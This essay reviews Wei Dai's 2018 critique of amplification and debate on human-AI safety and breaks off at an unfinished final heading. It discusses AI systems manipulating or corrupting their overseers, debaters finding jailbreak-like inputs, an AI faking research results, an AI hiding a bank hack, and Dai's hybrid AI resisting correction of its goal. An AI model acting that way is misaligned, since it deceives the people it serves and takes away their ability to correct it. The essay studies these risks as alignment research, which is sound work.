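# Wei Dai's "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" and Its Critique of Amplification

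## What the post argues

"Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" is a short essay that Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-time writer on AI risk, posted on 16 December 2018 to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Dai argues that human values can fail in unfamiliar conditions, much as machine-learning systems do, and that an AI that sincerely tries to help people could therefore damage their values. Much of the reasoning is in a companion post from three days earlier and in the comments on both posts, where Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and others questioned Dai about the details.

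The argument borrows two ideas from machine learning. Distributional shift occurs when a system faces a kind of situation unlike those it learned from. A spam filter trained on an office's English mail will start to misjudge messages once the office takes on Brazilian clients and half the mail is in Portuguese. An adversarial example is an input that someone finds or builds to make a system misjudge it, as when a spammer keeps rewording an advertisement until the filter lets it through. According to the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, there are hundreds or even thousands of papers on defences but essentially one method of attack, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the input in whatever direction increases the system's error.

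Dai uses the term "human safety problem" for a way in which people, like AI systems, behave badly on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. The harm at issue is value corruption, a change in someone's values that they would reject on careful reflection, whether it happens by accident or because someone else wanted it.

In alignment research, the overseer is the person whose judgments train an AI, and the user is the person the finished AI serves. They may be different people, as in Christiano's example of a Google engineer and a visitor to the company's website. An AI has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its user wants. Corrigibility, in Christiano's sense, means trying to help a person while keeping that person informed and in control.

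Iterated amplification is Christiano's method for training AIs on work too hard for one person to judge. A person aided by copies of an AI trains a stronger AI, then uses copies of the stronger one to help train the next, and so on. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge or a model of one. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.

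### Corruption by accident

In the first half of the post, Dai describes four ways that AIs could corrupt people despite being "aligned" in the ordinary sense of wanting to help.

AI systems could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such strange situations, that moral development cannot keep up. People's values then stop applying or give answers that are close to random. In the comments on the companion post, Dai gives the example of someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that the game has evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, whether saving the state first makes it acceptable even with no plan to resume, and whether it matters that identical copies are running elsewhere in the galaxy. Leaving the game on forever is not a safe default, because if shutting it down was acceptable,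 the player has wasted resources that could have created more value elsewhere.

Dai also writes that AIs could invent options that are irresistible to parts of human motivation, such as more addictive versions of video games and social media.

The route closest to machine learning starts with an AI trying to work out what its user most wants. It proposes options, observes the user's reactions and moves towards whatever the user rates higher. Dai points out that this can amount to a search for adversarial examples on the user's own values, even if nobody intends harm. If the user overrates a few options out of millions, a weak search will probably never reach them, but a strong search tends to settle on one, because a badly overrated option will outscore the good options that the user rates correctly.

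Finally, an AI could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because the user asked for help thinking a question through.

Dai grants that new addictions and disruptive technologies would arrive without AI, but argues that AI would by default accelerate such inventions more than it accelerates our understanding of how to handle them safely.

One commenter replied that an AI much smarter than Dai would surely notice the danger and avoid it. Dai answered that some users will not care about corruption, and under some alignment schemes their AIs would not care either. He added that even an AI whose user is worried will face choices it cannot make without consulting the user, when the question itself might corrupt them. A very cautious AI may be unable to decide, or may make a long series of poor but "safe" decisions, while a less cautious one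 may corrupt the user despite trying hard not to.

### Corruption on purpose

The second half of the post concerns a world with many AIs, some unaligned and some aligned with different people. Everyone has a reason to use their own AI to shift other people's values to their own advantage, even when the others lose more than the manipulator gains.

Dai thinks attackers have an advantage because successful manipulation is easy to measure. An AI can check whether the target now professes the new values, or has begun to act in ways that benefit the manipulator, and can learn from each attempt. Defence has no comparable test, since nobody knows how to distinguish manipulation from useful information. Refusing all outside contact, even with other humans, who might be passing on what some AI wants said, could protect a person but would also cut them off from the conversations through which moral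 views improve.

Simple values are also easier to protect than complex ones. Someone with simple, settled values, or an AI with a simple goal, can block any message that might change them, but someone with complex values who is still unsure about morality cannot do that without giving up on learning. Dai acknowledged in the comments that thoughtful people can also be tempted to manipulate others. Dai might be willing to manipulate someone whose values were very likely wrong, such as a person who only wants to maximize the glory of their god, especially if that person was trying to manipulate Dai.

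Shah, then a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, asked why value corruption deserved special attention, since competing AIs could do many bad things, such as start arms races, and it seemed better to avoid such competition altogether. Dai replied that AIs might become very good at cooperating, perhaps even merging in a way that each side can verify, which could prevent most forms of conflict. But the terms of any deal would still reflect the prior balance of power, which in a contest over values favours those whose values are simple and certain. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter 38*, called this plausible but was not confident either way, and both had only general arguments to rely on.

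### Where amplification comes in

The only alignment scheme Dai names in the post is Dai's own hybrid approach (explained below); the post does not mention iterated amplification or debate. The two problems differ in whether anyone intends the corruption. Bad philosophy is one of the four accidental routes, rather than the second problem that a reader who knows Dai's other work might expect it to be.

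The link to amplification comes from the companion post of 13 December, "Three AI Safety Related Ideas". In it, Dai warns designers against assuming that humans are safe and then trying to prove by induction that increasingly powerful AIs are safe when humans train them and work alongside them. The starting case of such a proof would be that a human is safe, and the step would be that a safe team trains a safe successor, which joins the team for the next round. If the starting case is false, the proof doesn't show that the final AIs are safe, even if the step is valid.

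Dai does not name Christiano's scheme in that passage, but the description fits it closely. Shah made the matching point in favour of amplification and debate in *Alignment Newsletter 38*. He argued that both use reasoning learned from humans, so a person's desirable properties, such as good habits of belief, should carry over to the amplified version. The same reasoning seems to apply to undesirable properties.

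In the companion post, Dai also sees AI as an opportunity to address human safety problems, either by moving power from probably unsafe humans to AIs designed from scratch to be safe, or by supporting the safeguards people already have, such as moral reflection.

Dai also has a more technical worry about which kinds of thinking AI will speed up. Computer scientists sort problems into levels called the polynomial hierarchy. Near the bottom are problems whose solutions a computer can find or check quickly, such as whether a finished timetable has any clashes. Higher levels add layers of the form "for every move there is a reply", as in deciding whether a plan survives all possible countermeasures. Dai argues that several approaches to alignment would mostly accelerate intellectual progress that resembles the low-level problems. That would be bad if philosophical progress belongs high in the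 hierarchy or outside it, or if nobody knows how to restate it as a low-level problem. Dai's example is a world without nuclear weapons, where several nations get an aligned AI that is superb at weapons design and barely better than people at anything else. Nuclear weapons would then arrive sooner, even though everyone might prefer that they never exist. This is also one way that power could grow faster than moral development.

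Dai later separated the critique of amplification from the human problems. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of Dai's past arguments published on 9 November 2025, puts amplification under problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas, alongside corrigibility. "Human-AI safety" has its own heading, which covers distributional shift and two of its consequences: power corrupting people, or perhaps revealing what they were like all along, and AI manipulating humans, intentionally or not. The 2018 post is therefore best read as a claim about people, and whether it damages a given scheme depends on how much that scheme relies on them.

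### The hybrid approach

In the companion post, Dai proposes what the 16 December post calls the hybrid approach, in which an AI learns from actual people but is ultimately accountable to idealized ones. An idealized human might be a whole-brain emulation living in a familiar, supportive virtual environment with other people for company. Powerful agents from the physical world could not reach this person, who would not face any situation before being ready for it. The AI's final goal would refer to whatever a group of these people would settle on after long reflection.

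Running the emulations would take far too much computing power, at least at the start. Dai therefore suggests giving the AI a hint that it can serve the final goal for now by learning from the real people around it, since their views are good evidence of what the idealized group would say. If the real people later become corrupted, the AI may become capable enough to stop relying on them and work out the answer directly from the final goal. Dai added in the comments that the AI should protect itself from the start rather than wait for signs of trouble, because everyone might be corrupted in the same direction and so never disagree. It should also resist any attempt by real humans to change its final goal.

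That last requirement means the AI is not corrigible by living people, so if its builders have described the idealized group badly, nobody can repair the mistake. One commenter suggested that corrigibility need not conflict with safety, because an AI could be corrigible by an idealized human instead of a real one. Dai thought some tension would remain, since idealized humans are not perfectly safe either.

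Shah objected on different grounds, arguing that people in a real situation may judge it better than people who reason about it from a safe distance. Shah cited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who said he considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. Shah also applied Dai's premise in reverse, saying that the real world is a distributional shift for someone who has only lived in a safe environment.

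Christiano answered that if an experience improves a person's views, the idealized person can choose to have it. Dai similarly said that idealized humans may widen their experience, including by being waterboarded, once they have found a safe way to do so, but nobody forces strange inputs on them before then. Shah had thought the aim was to keep people away from corrupting experiences altogether, and withdrew the claim about trusting real humans more after this was clarified.

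The withdrawal settles only that objection. Christiano mentioned two ways idealization might itself distort a person. An emulated human could conclude that they are probably in a simulation and act differently, or could put their emulated self's interests ahead of the original's. Another commenter noted that such people would be only as good as the predictions used to create them, and would have all the usual human weaknesses if anyone took them out of their safe surroundings.

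### Are human values like a machine-learning system?

The argument so far depends on the comparison between values and trained systems, and commenters objected to it on several grounds. One asked how a person's values could be wrong at all. An image classifier is wrong when it calls a cat a dog because the animal is in fact a cat, but a person's values seem to have no standard outside themselves to match.

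Dai admitted to having no formal answer. Intuitively, a person's values make sense in a small region of possibilities and are random beyond it, and it seems wrong to treat the random part as what the person really wants. In an exchange with a DeepMind researcher that same month, Dai described a user who is itself an AI and has learned only partial preferences. These give sensible answers for a narrow range of situations and "I don't know" or random guesses for the rest. If a helper pushes the world into the range of random guesses because one guess happens to assign a high value, it has followed the user's preferences to the letter, but most people would not call that help.

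The commenter still objected, expecting to be indifferent between two utterly alien situations rather than to rank them randomly, and added that every basic value is arbitrary because nothing further justifies it. Dai partly conceded the first point, saying that people probably apply their values to a mental picture of the world rather than to the world directly, so in a sufficiently alien situation the picture breaks down and no evaluation takes place. But the process that forms the picture can also go wrong, and Dai suggested that many ineffective charities work like adversarial examples against the part of the mind that judges whether we are helping others. On the second point, Dai held that arbitrariness comes in degrees. A value learned in childhood, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. Philosophical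 reasoning might then show whether there is a right way to extend the less arbitrary values to new cases.

A different commenter argued that if people can never recognize the cases where their values misfire, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, they are immune and so is an accurate model of them. This overlooks that recognition depends on time and circumstance. Someone may be able to see through a bad argument after a month with sensible friends, yet still act on it the evening they hear it. Value corruption happens when people fail to recognize an error that they would recognize under better conditions, and the hybrid approach tries to use that difference.

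Shah raised what seems to me the most substantial doubt, that explicit reasoning should tell people when they are facing something like an adversarial example. Shah expected quick intuitions to be badly wrong in new environments but was not convinced that careful thought would be. Dai replied that careful thought may eventually reach the right answer, given time and friendly company, though perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. In the meantime, a wrong argument can be very persuasive. Intuition and reasoning do check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree, but both can err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or people can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where mere humans had already got past these checks.

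Shah was persuaded "on balance", but with the important reservation that explicit reasoning has let people function far outside the environment in which they evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from. Shah also mentioned a finding that supports Dai's argument. Adversarial examples often fool networks of quite different designs, so polling several networks gives little protection. It is an open question whether intuition and reasoning share blind spots in the same way.

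Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, reported that images built to fool computer models also affect human perception, and named targeted manipulation of people as a major personal fear about AI. The result makes it harder to maintain that only machines have this weakness. But perceiving a picture is fast and automatic, the kind of judgment that Shah had already conceded, and the finding is not evidence about whether a person's considered moral views would be similarly vulnerable.

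Christiano asked what the comparison adds, since everyone agrees that people behave badly on some inputs, and the available remedies look quite different from those for software. Dai answered that it had changed the expected size of the problem. Dai had previously thought of human failures as something like bugs that show up in rare cases, but now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs. An AI can learn where rare failures are and avoid them. But if sensible behaviour is rare, almost any large change in circumstances takes people out of the safe region, so an AI has to locate the edge of that region before it helps with anything ambitious.

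Christiano accepted more of this than the question suggests, including that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He still disagreed mildly about how much the problem matters and how much extra work on it would help, and he planned to keep working on intent alignment, where years of accumulated intuition gave him an advantage. Dai's stronger claim, about the small region, rests only on the analogy. Nobody in the threads proposed a way to measure the region's size, and the long record of human reasoning in unfamiliar conditions is a reason to think it is larger than Dai feared, at least when nothing powerful is searching for ways to push people outside it.

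## The case of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification relies on human judgment in every round, so Dai's claim about people applies directly to it. Suppose someone asks whether a town should replace its old bridge, a question too big for one person to answer well in an hour. A person splits it into parts, such as what repairs would cost and where the traffic would go, gives each part to a copy of the current AI, and combines the copies' answers into an overall answer. Engineers then train a new AI to give that overall answer on its own. Copies of the new AI replace the old ones, and the person moves on to harder questions.

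*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The simplest version of iterated amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). With unlimited data, model size and training time, M would eventually match what Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". This is an enormous tree of people, each of whom answers a question by consulting others further down.

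The argument for safety is the kind of induction that Dai warned about in the companion post, and it depends on corrigibility being preserved in every round. A corrigible person working with corrigible copies must form a corrigible team, and training must produce a successor that behaves as the team did. If both conditions hold in every round, the last AI is as corrigible as the first, however capable it is.

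### Shielding the overseer

As early as October 2016, Christiano pointed out that people fail on some inputs, such as trickery and threats, and that an AI that imitates people well will fail on the same inputs.

In *Universality and security amplification*, he distinguishes these failures from random ones. He writes that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, but a large group of copies of him could absorb one bad member. A clever argument for sabotaging the group is more dangerous because if it convinces one copy, it will convince ten. He uses "security amplification" to mean combining people or AIs into a group that is harder to corrupt than any single member.

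The proposed method prevents any single copy of the agent from seeing the whole input. Christiano imagines an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Some copies could each look at one word and answer questions about it, while others work with descriptions such as "the sentence made of these words". Together they might work out what the sentence means without any copy reading the phrase.

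Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls a person who sees only such small pieces a low-bandwidth overseer. The pieces have to be very small, since even a 30-bit query has 2^30 possible values, about 1.07 billion. Christiano estimates that one person producing a test query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so covering every value would take about 5,400 person-years. That is expensive but conceivable. He also expects testers who look for trouble to find it 10 to 1,000 times as often as testers who pick queries at random.

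A page of text is far too large by comparison. By Saunders's conversion, 38 words of typical English correspond to about 10^30 possibilities, so a 500-word page corresponds to roughly 10^395. Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10^8 queries contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10^30. Those two numbers correspond to about 10 and 38 words, or 6 and 24 pixels of a greyscale image.

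Christiano measures a query's complexity by how rarely it would turn up, rather than by its length. He imagines picking queries at random with a mixture of all the harmless methods he might use. Half the time, he picks a query and then takes a subquestion that comes up in answering it. If a query Q turns up with probability μ(Q), its complexity is k(Q) = −log μ(Q). In base 2, a query that turns up once in 2^30 draws has a complexity of 30 bits.

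Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest query that can corrupt a person. If a group can break every query at or above kᴬ into pieces below it, no member sees a query that can corrupt them. Corrupting the group then takes a more complex attack than corrupting one person does, and building groups out of groups would raise the threshold again.

This works only if the pieces are simpler than the whole. For example, the subquestion "when did this happen?" might come from a query about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If each query has N subquestions, a subquestion is simple enough when no single parent query accounts for more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the queries that could have led to it. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about its parent query. This definition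 shows that the protection comes from removing context, though Christiano expected a better one to replace it.

Some attacks might still work despite the splitting. One of the four accidental routes in Dai's December post is an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Such an argument doesn't depend on any particular word, and somebody eventually has to judge whether its conclusion follows. Christiano hoped a group could do this abstractly, by asking whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b without unpacking all three. He saw that an argument could in principle convince the group, then convince it again when it reviewed its own reasoning, and so on without end. But he found it hard to construct a plausible example of a wrong argument like that, and was unsure whether one that passed every review should be called wrong.

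### Dai's dilemma

In the spring of 2018, about eight months before the post on human-AI safety, Dai replied with *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* It starts with translation, an example Dai had earlier put to Christiano. Someone who knows English and French can translate a sentence without being able to say how. The knowledge is in the connections between neurons, and the person can use it only by reading the sentence. If several people each see only a fragment of it, much of that knowledge is lost.

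Christiano had accepted this. He wrote that after enough rounds, the AI might know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He called the human in such a system an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion or so most common queries, but he still proposed to go ahead.

Dai argued that helpfulness is like translation. To help someone while keeping them in control, the helper forms a picture of them, works out what they meant, and balances the request against their values. Most of this relies on knowledge that the helper cannot put into words. An overseer who sees only fragments would be too literal and often wouldn't notice that a request was ambiguous, since noticing ambiguity takes a good grasp of the language.

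If the overseer sees large pieces of a task, one of those pieces may corrupt the overseer, and Saunders notes that a corrupted copy of the overseer could pass the attack on to other copies. If the overseer sees only small pieces, the AI doesn't learn what it needs to be helpful.

Christiano answered that the AI could learn the missing skills from the outside world, including from human experts. Dai objected that if the early AIs contribute only literal-minded steps, it is unclear why anyone should use amplification rather than ordinary machine learning to learn these skills. He also argued that an AI that learns from outside humans faces the same choice again. It can show them large pieces and risk corrupting them, in which case it learns a corrupted idea of helpfulness, or it can show them small pieces and miss most of what they know.

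Saunders also pointed out that if the set of possible inputs is finite, one could record what the human does with each and replace the human with the resulting table. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, including about philosophy, and the AI would learn from that rather than learning to reason from humans in the usual sense. After Saunders suggested that AI researchers could train overseers to spot ambiguities, Dai raised the same worry in the comments, comparing such overseers to "human transistors" and asking why one wouldn't simply write the algorithm. Christiano answered that amplification could make a correct but hopelessly slow algorithm fast enough to compete, and that people who see small inputs can still do far more than hand-written code.

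### Incompetence and bad intent

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a failure. Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would find this immoral. Christiano called that incompetence. He would call it incorrigible only if, for instance, the AI hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought incorrigibility was much easier to rule out, because it requires the AI to actively undermine the user, while incompetence only requires ignorance. Another participant disagreed about the bank example, arguing that an AI that optimizes a rough model of someone's morals too hard has a flaw in its goals as well as its knowledge.

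The distinction matters because Christiano could accept an AI that makes some mistakes. In his June 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he argued that corrigible systems lie in a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes. An ordinary agent with a slightly distorted copy of its overseer's preferences will build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible agent will try to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, because even a rough model of the overseer is enough to predict that the overseer would want the model improved. Small errors should therefore shrink over time, and values that drift during amplification should drift back, as long as the drift never becomes large enough to destroy corrigibility.

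This answers part of Dai's objection, since an overseer who is somewhat too literal might still produce an AI that asks questions and improves. But the basin corrects the AI's errors about the overseer, and an overseer persuaded by a bad argument will approve of the wrong result. Christiano also granted in the essay that learned corrigibility is vulnerable to robustness failures and cannot by itself protect against them. An attack on the overseer can cause such a failure, so the basin argument still needs security amplification, or something like it, to protect the overseer.

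The induction also doesn't follow from each member's good behaviour. Christiano told Dai that a giant organization of aligned agents can be unaligned, and that he hoped to show that alignment survives each round but had no easy argument for it. His example was a group that first asks what the user wants and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Although both questions seem harmless, the second treats a guess about what the user wants as the final goal. A group fully committed to that guess has no reason to check it with the user and may have a reason to prevent correction.

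Christiano said it is better to ask what to do given that these are the group's best guesses about the user's values. Dai had thought the original version already included that uncertainty, and estimated that over 80% of readers would also be confused by the passage. The overseers would need to get this right in every decomposition, and Christiano did not yet know exactly what to tell them. In a comment on *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), he agreed that nobody had precisely defined corrigibility or found a training method that would ensure it.

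Dai and Christiano were closer to agreement by the end of the exchange. Dai added a note to the post saying that he used "corrigibility" differently than Christiano did. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification might work. He agreed that a small core of reasoning couldn't reliably detect ambiguity, and hoped for one that would get better at this with amplification.

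Dai replied that an early-stage AI would then have to refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a typical human assistant. Christiano didn't think it would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, since understanding the user is only one of many things that affect the danger. He conceded that even a good core would leave open whether people can avoid "value drift over the process of deliberation", which is close to the problem Dai raised in December.

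### Humans as trainers and as users

Shah suggested a simpler remedy in the December thread. Each AI could have its own supervisors, whose extensive training had removed the relevant weaknesses. The AI would learn their habits of thought, so it would consider whether humanity was ready for a technology before handing it over.

Christiano replied that humans have two roles in amplification. Some train the AI to reason corrigibly, and the AI then serves a user whose real wishes it has to discover. Intent alignment requires dealing with the trainers' failures, partly through training and partly by using people in ways that tolerate their remaining weaknesses, most of which he thought could not be removed. Successful research on the foundations of reasoning might even make human trainers unnecessary. But nobody can replace the user with a trained expert, because the AI is meant to help that user.

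For users, Christiano suggested other measures, such as research on how people deliberate well and what corrupts them, AIs that are particularly good at helping people clarify what they want, and institutions or default settings that make manipulation less likely. He expected AI systems to do most of this work eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen first.

Shah had meant only the trainers. Dai asked whether the supervisors would also have to stop everyone else from running an AI without such training, and warned that so much power could corrupt them. It would be hard to devise training that reliably prevented this. Shah agreed that the problem was real but was not sure it was fatal. If the supervisors do have to control who can run an AI, the plan depends on a few people not being corrupted by sudden power, which Dai's post gives as a cause of value corruption.

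Dai also noticed that the 2017 essay mentions only one human, who is both the AI's trainer and its user. Christiano explained that the overseer would train the AI to answer questions such as how to be corrigible to a customer he called Alice. Dai pointed out that Google's AI would not tell Alice how to hack a bank or let her modify the AI, so a better description might be "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies". The exchange shows that a safe trainer doesn't guarantee a safe relationship with the user, even if the user's values are sound.

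One commenter in the December threads had already raised the problem of human failures with respect to amplification specifically. Christiano worked on something else because he mildly disagreed with Dai about priorities and had a head start on intent alignment, but neither is a reason to think that amplification would also solve Dai's problem.

### Amplification after 2018

Hubinger discusses human error only briefly. He writes that whether HCH is aligned probably depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and what they do. They might follow a misaligned policy by accident or on purpose, though he notes possible ways to address this. He counts it as an advantage that all the optimization comes from humans, whose actions the designers can control, but this is less reassuring if one accepts Dai's premise.

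Christiano later added a note to his 2016 essay saying that his basic approach to security amplification still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution, the splitting procedure described above, clearly couldn't work on its own. A reader who searched LessWrong for either term found only one passing reference in three years.

In 2023 Dai asked why interest in amplification and debate seemed to have waned outside OpenAI. Christiano replied that neither was likely to scale up indefinitely without major conceptual progress, partly because research on debate had revealed a difficulty with misleading arguments. But he also said that breaking tasks into parts was a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the major laboratories. Dai then asked for positive arguments that HCH would be good, given how unreliable human reasoning is about morality and much else, and invited Christiano to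 guess how future historians would explain its success.

Amplification now appears mostly as one of several methods of scalable oversight, in which weaker overseers supervise stronger AIs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists it among these methods and models a nested arrangement, in which each overseer supervises a somewhat stronger system that then supervises the next. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. A chess player with that advantage would expect to score about 91%. The result covers gaps in ability but not corruption of the first overseer, so if anything it is optimistic about Dai's case.

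Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes another obstacle, which is that human overseers may lack the relevant knowledge to begin with. It says that AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, has an intuitive understanding of them that far exceeds any human's. The translator in Dai's example does have the relevant knowledge, although splitting the task would lose it.

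ARC, the research centre that Christiano founded, is looking for ways to study an AI's learned algorithm and estimate from it how often the AI will do something rare and unacceptable. This resembles the old search for bad inputs, but it examines the AI's workings rather than the human's. The idea of corrigibility has outlasted the training scheme, which is also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Posts from 2026 that link to Christiano's 2017 essay include one addressed to "IDA skeptics" and one called *Against Corrigibility*.

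The half of Dai's dilemma about small pieces is now much weaker. It assumed that an AI would learn about language and people through the overseer, but language models now learn most of this from enormous amounts of ordinary text. This is close to the alternative Dai raised in 2018, when asking why one wouldn't use machine learning directly. However, learning this way lacks the protection that small pieces were supposed to give, so a model can also learn whatever is wrong with the human judgment in the text.

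The half of the critique about large pieces still holds. Whenever a person has to read a whole plan or argument to judge it, something in it may lead them to approve what they would reject on careful reflection, and training will then reward the AI for producing more of the same. Christiano's distinction between incompetence and bad intent doesn't remove this risk, because an AI can sincerely try to help and still learn from a mistaken judgment.

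## The case of debate

In debate, a person judges only a small part of each problem. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Suppose the town with the old bridge has two copies of an AI debate its question. One argues for a new bridge because repairs would cost more over thirty years. The other disputes the estimate of how fast the steel is rusting. The first cites an inspection report, and the argument narrows until the judge only has to decide whether the report supports the estimate. The AI that wins this point wins the debate.

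A complete examination would follow every argument and every reply. If each statement has five possible replies and the debate lasts ten turns, it can go 5^10 ways, or nearly ten million. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call this infeasible computation M. It consults human judges, or AI simulations of them, at the end of every branch.

Debate follows a single branch of the tree of possible arguments. A strong debater can foresee and avoid lines of argument that would lose, so the result on that branch is evidence about the result of exploring the whole tree. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though the players never try the alternatives.

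In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in NEXP, a class whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. NEXP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, so idealized debate would extend beyond the low-level problems that Dai expected AI to speed up most. Nobody knows how much of the result carries over to debaters with realistic limits.

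But debate is meant to produce the answer that M would have given. If the people at the ends of the branches are consistently wrong, M is wrong too, and a perfect debate reaches the same wrong answer in less time.

Random mistakes do much less harm. If each of 101 judges independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Adding judges doesn't remove a systematic human error, because people make it consistently. If each of the 101 has a 60% chance of sharing the same misconception, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

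A separate weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem, concerns the debaters' abilities rather than the judge's values. A proof might have a thousand steps and a false conclusion. Both debaters may know that some step is wrong but be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Under the older rules, a debater who can't point to the flaw loses, so a dishonest debater can win with such arguments even if the judge is flawless.

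In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a protocol meant to remove that advantage. One AI breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The protocol works only for questions whose answer doesn't change when those probabilities shift slightly, and gives no answer to the rest.

### The assumption of good human input

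Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, wrote a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their case concerns an AI that does AI research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The danger is that the AI might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" outlines an argument that training has made the AI good at debate, that an AI good at debate gives mostly correct answers, that continued training keeps its error rate low during use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. The paper presents this as an argument that nobody can yet make convincingly.

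The second of these steps depends on what they call good human input. People's judgments must have only limited systematic error, and so must the AI that simulates those people, since it will do most of the judging. To check the human judgments, they suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the judge's decision with the right answer. They concede that good results there may not carry over to fields without such checks, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that nobody knows how much error is acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

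They also limit the AI to technical and conceptual questions about AI research and exclude any that involve value judgments, which leaves out the questions that worry Dai most. This limit may be hard to keep, because a second copy of the AI is supposed to help the company's staff decide which research to prioritize, and priorities depend partly on what people value.

Dai wrote in the comments on the forum version that he feared the system would expose the judges, real or simulated, to distributional shift, by accident or on purpose. Another commenter replied that the plan was to keep the questions asked in deployment similar to those in training, and to continue training throughout. Dai answered that the problem could arise during training. A judge might face an unfamiliar kind of question and give a confused answer, or need a long time to think it through philosophically. A debater might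 also find an odd input that works on a person the way a jailbreak works on a chatbot.

### Irving's protocol for errors in unknown places

Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which UK AISI published on 14 May 2025. He treats the human as an oracle, a device that answers questions but whose workings are hidden. He writes the oracle as H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. The output is a distribution because a person may answer the same question differently on different days.

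Earlier theory assumed that M is safe when it consults H, no matter how H errs. Irving thought this was a strong assumption and replaced it with the weaker one that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, without anyone having to know which questions those are.

The debate itself is lopsided. Alice, one of the AIs, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob also chooses a rule R that marks some questions, and whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can replace the answer with any other. The only limit is that R may mark no more than a fraction ε of questions:

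Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors in any fraction ε of the answers.

If there are a million ordinary questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, people may be wrong about 10,000 of them, so Bob can overwrite any 10,000 answers. If Alice's case depends on one human answer, Bob can overwrite it and Alice loses, even if the answer was right. If Alice has 10,001 lines of support with no question in common, Bob can't break them all, and Alice can argue from one that remains. A claim that everyday experience confirms in countless ways might therefore pass this test, while a moral verdict that depends on a single intuition would fail.

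The example also shows why the choice of μ matters. Without Bob's rule, the debaters decide which questions reach the judge. If they steer every query into the 10,000 that people get wrong, the judge is always wrong. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions people normally face, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters actually put to them. In that case, people's error rate is 1% on the natural distribution and 100% on the induced one.

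If Bob's limit applies to the natural distribution of questions, he can overwrite all 10,000 wrong answers and the steering fails. But the designers may not know that distribution. They can always infer the induced distribution from the debaters' behaviour, but if the limit applies to the induced distribution, Bob can correct only 1% of the queries, while the judge is wrong about all of them.

Questions of the kind Dai worries about hardly ever come up in ordinary life. Bob's allowance is measured against natural questions, so Bob can overwrite nearly all of Dai's questions while using almost none of it, and Alice can rarely win an argument that depends on them. The aim, according to UK AISI's research agenda, is to detect when some choice of errors could flip the answer and to report uncertainty in that case. This would protect people from a confident wrong answer, but it would often leave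 them with no answer on the questions where they most need help.

The protocol is also hard to carry out because R covers far too many questions for Bob to write it down. Irving suggested freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The designers would ask Cliff whether to reject each question, resetting him every time to keep his answers consistent, and would check that he doesn't reject too many questions drawn from μ. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to let him do this work gradually during the debate.

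### Dai's questions and Irving's answers

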